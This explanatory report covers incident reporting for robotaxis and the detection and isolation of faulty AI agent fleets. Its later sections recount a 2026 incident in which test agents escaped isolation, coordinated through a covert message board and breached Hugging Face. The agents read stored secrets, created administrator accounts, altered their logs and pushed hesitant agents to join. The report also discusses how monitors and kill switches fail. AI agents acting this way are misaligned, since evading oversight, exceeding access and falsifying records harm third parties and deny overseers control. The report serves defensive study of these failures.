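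| 100 cars stall in traffic | None | A vehicle hits one and causes more than $1,000 of damage | Immobilisation, for each car that a person has to retrieve or drive |
| Crash puts someone in hospital | Within five days | Nothing, if the system was engaged | The same report in the federal format |

Only the crash with an injury is certain to produce a federal report. Driving into floodwater may not count as a crash, because floodwater is not a road user or, on an ordinary reading, property. If the car stalls and a truck tows it away, the tow probably doesn't trigger a report either, because a tow-away matters only after a crash. An empty car could therefore float down a street without its operator owing NHTSA a crash report, though the operator would have to include the incident in its monthly report if the car scraped a parked one.

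Whether a car's mistake at a closed road must be reported depends on luck. If a software fault makes the car drive between the cones and it hits a worker, a report is due within five days, but the same fault need not be reported if the car misses the crew.

The mass stall shows a weakness in the 30-second rule. If the driving system shuts down and leaves a car in a fast lane, a lorry might hit it five minutes later. The system wasn't engaged during the 30 seconds before the impact, so the order, read literally, doesn't require a report, however serious the crash. There is also no impact to report if a stalled car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, or if a passenger breaks a wrist when the car brakes hard without hitting anything.

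NHTSA has other sources. Manufacturers must tell it when they find a safety defect, which is how Waymo's flooding and construction-zone faults reached the public record. It also follows complaints and the news, and media reports prompted its school-bus investigation. In a letter of 8 July 2026, quoted by Mondaq, the agency told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. These sources can reveal faults, but a company files a defect report only after it has decided that it has a defect, and the news covers only incidents that somebody saw.

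NHTSA argues that collecting reports of near misses would add to companies' burden. That is persuasive for a broad category such as hard braking, which a large fleet might do thousands of times a week, but much weaker for events that are rare and easy to define, such as entering a construction zone. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours, so reporting the thirteen construction-zone entries that Waymo's recall filing dates to April and May 2026 would have taken about 26 hours of staff time.

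## Why operators withhold failures and what makes them report

Writing a report takes an operator two hours, which is a smaller burden than the possible consequences. The report can become evidence in a lawsuit, frighten customers away and lead a regulator to suspend a permit. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as pedestrians in other cities and operators that run the same software.

Suppose the operator of the invented delivery fleet would lose $10 million by reporting its software fault, mostly because the city would halt its robots for a few weeks. Five other operators run the same software, and a warning would save each of them $5 million in accident costs. The report would save those five operators $25 million in total, but the operator that made it would get none of that money.

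### When concealment pays

Call the cost of an honest report R. If the operator conceals the fault and somebody finds out, it pays R anyway, plus an extra amount P for the concealment, which includes fines and lost trust. If the chance of discovery is p, concealment is cheaper on average when:

p × (R + P) < R

Reporting a failure honestly therefore costs an operator less than withholding it only if the chance of discovery is higher than R ÷ (R + P). The table shows this threshold when an honest report costs $10 million.

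| Extra cost of concealment if discovered | Honesty is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 99% |
| $2 million | 83% |
| $10 million | 50% |
| $90 million | 10% |

Fines for the fault itself raise R. If they doubled R to $20 million while P stayed at $10 million, the threshold would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, and more operators would gain by concealing faults. Fines for concealment raise only P, and leniency towards operators who report lowers R, so both lower the threshold.

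Discovery becomes more likely as failures accumulate. If each robot that rolls into traffic has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, two failures a day give a 45 per cent chance of exposure within 30 days. But an operator that has its robots repaired after a week without reporting the fault has had only about 14 failures, which give a 13 per cent chance of exposure, and the other five operators' robots still have the fault.

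This calculation assumes that a company knows it has a fault and that somebody weighs the whole cost of hiding it. Neither assumption fits the two cases below very well.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that used software for some safety checks that earlier models had done with hardware. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

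The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and said the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have fired its electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL said no. In July, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a second patient. AECL couldn't reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch. AECL then modified the machine and claimed it was at least 100,000 times safer.

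After a third overdose, in December 1985, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about the patient's burns. AECL replied in February 1986 that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused them. It also said there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident only seven months earlier. The Yakima hospital kept using its machine.

On 21 March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a man a fatal overdose. AECL, the manufacturer, told the hospital that it knew of no earlier overdoses and suggested that he had received an electric shock. Engineers found no electrical fault, so the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

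The physicist and the machine's operator at Tyler then worked out how to reproduce the failure. If an operator corrected the type of beam within about eight seconds, part of the software did not register the change. The machine could then fire a beam at X-ray strength without the metal target that should have been in its path. AECL reported the accident to the FDA on 15 April and told hospitals to disable the key used for corrections. The FDA objected that AECL had explained neither the defect nor the danger in its letter. Regulators recommended that hospitals stop using the machines for routine treatment only after a different software fault caused a fatal overdose at Yakima in January 1987.

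If AECL had told Tyler about Hamilton and Yakima, the hospital would have had a good reason to keep its machine out of use in April. It's unclear whether AECL meant to deceive anyone. Its engineers seem to have believed that the machine couldn't overdose a patient, and a heavier penalty for concealment has little effect on a company that doesn't think it has anything to conceal. A way for hospitals to warn one another without going through AECL might have helped, and users began to create one when they formed a group in 1986. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and managed the software.

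### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Other Cruise cars had the same software and therefore the same fault.

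The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. At 3.45 a.m., an engineering director told colleagues in a 77-member chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the movement was discussed. According to notes from the preparation for Cruise's call with NHTSA, a company lawyer considered the movement the "biggest issue". The table shows what Cruise then disclosed.

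| Date and time | Recipient | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 10.30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video failed before the car moved again, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video at 1.40 p.m. |
| 3 October, 11.30 a.m. | California DMV | Nobody mentioned the dragging. Most Cruise staff present recalled playing the full video over a poor connection, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop |
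| 3 October, about 12.30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call left out the dragging. The two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video |
| 3 October, 2.37 p.m. | NHTSA | The written one-day report left out the dragging |
| 3 October, 3.30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video played properly. Officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it |
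| 10 October | NHTSA | The ten-day report gave no new information |
| 13 October | California DMV | Cruise uploaded the full video after the DMV insisted |
| 19 October | California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise sent the full video with a written account that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
| 3 November | NHTSA | An updated crash report described the dragging for the first time |

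Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. The company kept telling reporters well into the afternoon of 3 October that its car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, although its senior staff knew by then that the car had moved again.

That day, engineers also asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the evidence didn't justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. The cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks. For the first ten days, the DMV lacked the footage it needed to judge that decision.

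On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the agency cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which it treated as misrepresenting safety information. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV had learned of the movement from NHTSA. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in all its cities. On 2 November, it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the crash.

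The penalties came much later. In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why the commission shouldn't punish it for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. It eventually paid $112,500, the legal maximum, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information.

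Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million over its first two crash reports. For at least two years, it also had to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. When Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details.

In November 2024, Cruise settled a criminal case by accepting responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years while the company carried out a safety compliance programme.

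The three penalties totalled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the loss of the permit. Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce in December 2023. A year later, its majority owner, General Motors (GM), stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition, so the crash can't account for the whole loss.

A company acting purely in its own interest would have disclosed the dragging at once, because city officials had watched the video on the first day and NHTSA had a copy, so discovery was almost certain. Cruise's managers seem to have worried more about the next day's headlines, which were a smaller but immediate threat. Large fines imposed a year later may do little to deter managers who think this way.

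Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead them. The firm didn't interview any regulators and couldn't prove which video the DMV had seen. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that GM was also the firm's client and that the inquiry didn't cover GM's internal discussions.

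Ten months after the inquiry, Cruise accepted a charge that requires intent. Companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial, so this doesn't establish what any one employee intended, but it is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's conclusion. The inquiry still made many embarrassing internal messages public, and prosecutors counted that in Cruise's favour.

### Protecting people who report

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

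The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe events to this Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove everything that identifies the person, warn the aviation authorities of urgent hazards and add many of the accounts to a public database.

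Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the FAA had found no other violation by that person in the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA has received about two million reports. That is good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but it doesn't show how much safer the system has made flying.

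In 2001, Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the extra reports may have been about minor events, but the increase probably came mostly from controllers reporting more often rather than making more mistakes.

EU aviation law has a similar principle, called just culture. Staff don't face punishment for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but they do for gross negligence and wilful violations. A tired remote worker who misreads a camera image and sends a robotaxi into a closed lane has made an honest mistake. A worker who approves every request without looking in order to clear a queue is probably being reckless. Cases between these two depend a lot on who judges them. An employer could call a mistake reckless to distract from its own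 understaffing, so EU law requires companies to consult staff on their just-culture rules and gives employees an outside body to complain to.

This kind of protection suits employees much better than companies. One contractor at the Cruise crash saw a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and dozens of employees read the engineering director's message. A confidential outside channel would have let any of them tell someone other than their managers. Cruise itself shouldn't have received immunity, and NASA's system wouldn't offer immunity after a crash with a serious injury.

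### Penalties, logs and outside investigators

Criminal penalties for false or missing information can be far larger than Cruise's. In 2015, prosecutors announced that GM would forfeit $900 million, 1,800 times Cruise's criminal fine, and accept an independent monitor (Department of Justice, *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*). GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to customers and NHTSA.

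The case may have changed GM. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's chief lawyer reviewed the company's crash reports only after talking to GM, and that Cruise added the dragging to its November report after more urging from GM. But GM's experience hadn't prevented the earlier omissions at Cruise, which it controlled, and one episode is weak evidence of deterrence.

The threat of prosecution can also make companies report less. Lawyers may cut an early report down to what they can prove, when others need the engineers' best guess. A regulator can reduce this effect by asking specific questions and letting companies correct early mistakes without penalty. NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", yet some Cruise employees believed they had to describe only the collision. A question such as "Did the vehicle move again after it first stopped?" would have made it clear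 that they also had to describe what happened afterward.

Regulators are more likely to discover a withheld failure if they have direct access to the fleet's logs. Cruise had a 45-second video of its crash, from nine cameras, ready by 2.14 a.m., hours before any meeting with a regulator. If the law had required Cruise to send the video to the DMV automatically, there would have been no need to argue about a bad connection. When the DMV asked for a longer recording from all nine cameras, Cruise prepared one from six and left out the lower front views that showed the movement most clearly.

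Footage alone isn't enough, because viewers can miss what it shows. One Cruise executive showed the full video to the mayor's office and said she didn't notice the dragging, although she saw the car move again. Regulators also can't watch everything that thousands of cars record. Automatic transfer of footage therefore works best for a short list of events, such as a collision or an entry into a closed lane, and the company should still have to explain in writing what happened.

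Independent investigators can compel a company to hand over records and don't depend on it for fees. In the United States, nobody may use the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which removes one reason to withhold facts from the agency. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the NTSB found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Other developers could then check their own software for the same omission. However, the investigation took 20 months, and investigations of this kind are far too slow to help decide whether a fleet should run the next day. The NTSB also relies partly on the technical staff of the companies it investigates.

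### Confidentiality or publication

The case for confidentiality is strongest for events that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. If a remote worker nearly sends a car into a crowd and corrects the mistake in time, there may be no damage, no witness and no alarm. The worker loses nothing by staying silent. Publishing workers' names would end such reports, and the information would have no other source.

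Publication lets outsiders catch what a company omits and a regulator overlooks. The first public report of the dragging appears to have been a *Forbes* article of 6 October 2023, which quoted a San Francisco politician. Four days later, the DMV demanded the full video. The DMV says another agency told it about the movement, so the article may not have prompted the demand, but it did make it harder for Cruise to stay silent. US rules allow companies to withhold their written accounts of crashes, and when they do, researchers can't check those accounts for omissions. Publication also makes it more likely that other companies will be caught if they hide failures.

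NASA's aviation reporting system gets much of the benefit of both confidentiality and disclosure by publishing events without identifying the people involved. That works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. It would work badly for robotaxi companies, because an industry that small can protect an employee's identity but seldom a company's. Anyone who read about a driverless car in a closed freeway lane near San Francisco, for example, would guess that it was Waymo's.

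Near misses and mistakes that only staff know about therefore belong in a confidential system run by a third party, which should publish them without names. Other people usually see injuries, blocked ambulances and entries into closed roads, and the operator's logs record them, so confidentiality would bring in few extra reports. The operator should have to report these events publicly under its name, with an account of what happened and the software version, after removing the victims' personal details.

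Other operators also need to learn of a common fault faster than either system allows. If the fault is a security flaw, the authority should tell those operators privately and set a publication date in advance. Without that date, a company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never repairing it.

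## Detecting and isolating faulty AI agents

An AI agent is a running program, so its operator can start a thousand copies as easily as one. The copies usually run on the same model, the trained system that chooses each action, so any harmful tendency in the model is a fault they all share from the start. Faults can also begin in a single agent, for instance when it receives a bad instruction or saves a false note in its memory. These faults can spread because agents read what other agents write.

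Agents also often share logins and storage. SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI*, a trade commentary, describes an earlier generation of office software robots, nearly all of which shared credentials or used an employee's. That made it almost impossible to tell which robot had done what, or to contain a breach. Agents also work through other people's systems. An agent can send emails, move money or upload files to another company's server, and switching it off doesn't undo any of that.

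### What it takes to isolate an agent

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that handle refunds for online shops, and one of them starts refunding orders that nobody returned. If the operator ends that agent's run, the agent can't take any new actions, but a payment script it set to run every hour will keep running. The operator therefore also has to find and stop whatever the agent started.

Revoking a faulty agent's credentials prevents a leftover script or a restarted copy from using them. If 50 agents share one login, revoking it interrupts the other 49. Credentials that the agent found or created for itself are harder to revoke because the operator may not know they exist.

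The operator also has to close the channels that the agent shared with others, such as a common folder. If the faulty agent saved a note there claiming that every order over 30 days old qualifies for a refund, healthy agents may keep following it long after the faulty agent is removed. The operator has to remove such notes, along with any files the agent altered and accounts it created. If the fault lies in the model, the operator has to withdraw the model and every version derived from it, which is the equivalent of grounding a fleet.

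*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends an order for these steps when nobody knows where the fault is. The operator first revokes credentials, cuts outside connections, makes shared storage read-only and isolates the affected machines, none of which requires a diagnosis. Investigators then preserve logs stored elsewhere and record the exact version of the model, its instructions, its memory and its tools, because comparing models alone could miss a fault in the other parts. Finally, the operator rebuilds each part from a clean copy, runs a small trial and restores access gradually. At least one backup should be offline or under separate control, in case the agents damage the others. The paper is about agents secretly compromised by an attacker, but most of this advice applies equally to accidental faults.

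### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents began to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

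METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two of its staff had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They estimated that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

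The warnings began well before the breach. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run's agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The scanning may have looked like part of the exercise, since the run was a hacking test.

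Late on 4 July, the package service failed because the agents were using it so heavily. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

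This was a quick response by the ordinary standards of computer security, but it treated the package service as the faulty part. The model that had misused the service was running again after two days. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but agents had set up another by the afternoon of 8 July. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, so clearing the storage probably didn't remove what the model had learned from that board.

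OpenAI also failed to tell the leaders responsible for the July response about the message board, which responders had identified on 27 June and another team had seen a month earlier. If those leaders had known, they would have had a reason to ask, before starting thousands more agents, why isolated agents were talking to each other.

### The breach and the response

Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 4.38 a.m. UTC on 11 July. Early the next day, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but it doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The security team at OpenAI, the agents' operator, hadn't yet noticed the attack, so it was largely over before OpenAI began to respond.

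Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. At 12.03 p.m. on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service, and at 5.37 p.m. staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and created an administrator account.

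Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

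The research model took longer to withdraw. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been in light use.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the message board, late May | Package service taken offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
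| Alert, 27 June | Package service taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Alert, 27 June | First runs stopped, 19 July | 22 days |
| Hacking tests resume, 7 July | First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 4 days |
| First data taken, 11 July | Alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert, 19 July | First runs stopped, the same day | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First data taken, 11 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
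| First runs stopped, 19 July | Last known model version shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

Almost all of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents. An instant stop command would have saved five and a half hours on 19 July. A different decision on 27 June might have prevented the breach, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't start until after 7 July, so stopping one run in June would have helped only if it had also led OpenAI to examine the model.

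Five and a half hours is still a long time for a fleet of agents. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about 1.4 million actions before the first of them stopped.

The ten days at the end of the table reflect an inventory problem. Waymo could list every car that had the construction-zone fault, but OpenAI didn't find the last version of its research model until six days after reporting that the model's family had been shut down.

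### When most of the agents join in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

Outlier detection, which flags members that behave unlike the rest, would have given opposite results depending on the comparison group. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of the fleet, and a monitor that compared each agent with all the others could have picked them out. But a monitor that compared each agent only with those it communicated with, as robots in a swarm do, would have classified the attackers as normal and flagged the few agents that refused.

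Voting would have failed for the same reason. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that members exchanging unsigned messages are guaranteed to agree only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. For 533 agents, the limit is 177, and at least 480 joined the attack. Signed messages relax this limit. At least 19 agents started signing theirs, but they used the signatures to coordinate, and one appears to have obeyed a signed message without checking it.

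The agents' failures were far from independent. Nearly all the agents used the same model, and many had tasks that may have had no solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that concluded in its written reasoning that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A fault that spreads this way can start in one agent and become common within hours.

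On 8 July, three days before the attack, the agents would have broken a fixed rule such as "No agent in this test may contact an outside server". The agents that refused to take part could also have been useful informants. Some left the board and called the attack unethical in their reasoning, but no monitor was reading that reasoning at the time.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

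Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another program checks this text and the agent's actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the breach. It now requires such monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

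OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody independent has confirmed this. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI also studied the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so it is a much easier test for them than the next incident will be. A high detection rate on known cases doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitor would raise across millions of harmless runs.

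An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run on 27 June should have stopped under that rule, because the scanning was real. But staff who regard hacking as normal in a hacking test might still call such an alert false, so the rule needs to specify what is out of bounds in each test.

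Half an hour may also be too long. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data. Staff who took the full 30 minutes to decide would have been too late to prevent that, and OpenAI's target allows another 30 minutes to notify them.

A monitor can have the same fault as the agents it checks. METR had far too many transcripts for three people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Using a different developer's model as the monitor would reduce this risk.

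METR's findings are somewhat encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring. At least 20 per cent of the agents it studied expressed interest in altering the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning and often discussed these plans openly in it. Models may become less open if they learn that their reasoning is being read.

### An identity for each agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information such as who operates it, which system it belongs to and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Anyone dealing with a faulty agent could then report that specific agent, and the operator could look for the same fault in others of its kind. An aircraft's registration number similarly identifies one aircraft and leads to information about every other aircraft of the same type.

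The Hugging Face case shows the value of agent identifiers and their main weakness. Hugging Face had an OpenAI server name in its records, but the two companies did not connect their investigations until 20 July. A clear identifier on the agents' requests could have led to a phone call on 11 July. However, the agents were using other people's credentials and sending requests through third-party systems, so they would have been unlikely to present their identifiers. Identifiers are most useful for honest agents that malfunction. To handle other agents, a receiving system would have to refuse any agent without an identifier, and it would still need a way to recognise agents posing as humans.

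A company can assign identities to the agents it runs. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload an identity whose access they can revoke. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, wants that identity to be separate from that of the person who launched the agent. Otherwise, stopping the agent might also lock out the employee, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had acted.

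If each agent has its own credentials, an operator can revoke one agent's access without interrupting the others. SC Media's commentary also recommends that agents hold no permanent access, only permissions for a single task that end with it. Like short-lived certificates for cars, these permissions need no revocation list because they expire.

OpenAI's experience is a partial test of separate credentials, and the result was not encouraging. Many of its research agents had shared one credential for the package service. OpenAI removed that credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, but the agents soon found another way to use the service as a message board. Better credentials can limit what a login allows, but they don't prevent misuse that requires no login.

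### Logs that agents can't change

Investigators need a record of what each agent did, and agents may have a reason to alter it. The agents in the ExploitGym test had read that a scorer might check how they got their answers, and some found ways to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations it found were small experiments, though it noted that more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its automated graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received.

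Either way, a log is safer if something other than the agent's own machine writes it. If all requests pass through a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and other systems, the gateway can record them where the agent has no access. It can also block an unusual burst of requests. It can't record or block actions that stay inside the agent's machine, or requests that leave by a route nobody knew about, which was the problem in July.

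### Stop commands

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, sets out how to keep automated AI systems controllable. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from the system to a person or another system, what resources that transfer takes, and how to test that the controls work. The guidance is general and applies to many kinds of system, so a company that follows it still has to decide how fast its agents must stop and who may order them to.

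Operators need stop commands at several levels. Stopping one agent is enough for an individual fault, but on 19 July OpenAI had to stop every agent doing a particular test, and later every agent running on a family of models. OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or test. The version OpenAI discovered on 29 July shows why the tool needs an accurate list of what is running.

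Security companies have begun to sell stop commands too. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, CrowdStrike, which also advised OpenAI on its investigation, has a new tool that can end an agent's run, prevent it from restarting and cut it off from the customer's network. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* adds that an authorised administrator must trigger the tool, and that it initially works at the gateway, with control on individual computers to follow. These descriptions come from CrowdStrike, not from an independent test.

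Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a cybersecurity company, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". The delays in July support him. A person who has to approve every stop also needs to be awake, reachable and willing to risk halting something important. IT Brew asks who that person should be when one company supplies the software that contains the agent and another relies on it, and what would prevent an agent from disabling the switch. The second concern is reasonable because the secrets agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security tool. The stop command should therefore run on separate systems, with credentials that no agent can reach.

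### Stopping when nobody answers

A control room can't rely on someone answering every alert. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Neither was in place when OpenAI published its report. Some commercial tools can already act automatically. TechRadar mentions one from Trust3 AI that stops an agent when its security score falls below a set level.

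Whether to stop automatically depends on the cost of being wrong. Let q be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Stopping is better on average when:

q × H > (1 − q) × C, which gives q > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a real fault would cause $1 million of harm. If interrupting a test run costs $1,000, the system should stop the run whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If the agent screens a bank's payments for fraud and stopping it costs $500,000, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. A backup process that reduces the cost of a stop to $50,000 lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent. Fallback plans therefore keep a service running and also let an operator stop a suspicious agent much sooner.

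The case for automatic termination is strongest for test runs, because they have little value to anyone outside the laboratory. OpenAI's 27 June decision is hard to defend by this reasoning, since stopping meant only a delayed test.

### Agents that repair their own mistakes

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system in which an agent detects and repairs harm it has caused. A developer writes short rules in ordinary language. One rule has the agent check, each time it runs code, whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and ends its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

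The researchers tried the system on agents that wrote code, controlled a simulated household robot or used a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. It detected more than 90 per cent of the incidents. When a detected incident could be repaired, the repairs and the new rules worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On average, a check took between 7 and 12 seconds and a repair between 11 and 26 seconds, far faster than any human response in July. The checks made safe tasks take about 40 per cent longer.

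In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, however, the harm was irreversible. For example, an agent can't take back a file it has published online. The system checks for harm after each step, so in these cases it can only stop the harm from happening again.

It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent. At that rate, an operator whose 1,000 agents each did 20 tasks a day would face 700 false alarms daily. The browser agent also failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, which weakens that part of the evidence.

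The larger problem is that the agent judges itself. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest sending doubtful cases to a person or a separate checker. That would help when an agent makes an honest mistake, but it wouldn't have been enough at Hugging Face, where many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The experiments also tested only one agent at a time, so they don't show what would happen if other agents urged it to ignore its rules.

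### What US banks changed

Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized banks had set up teams to study the OpenAI incidents and look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, and some details come from only one of them.

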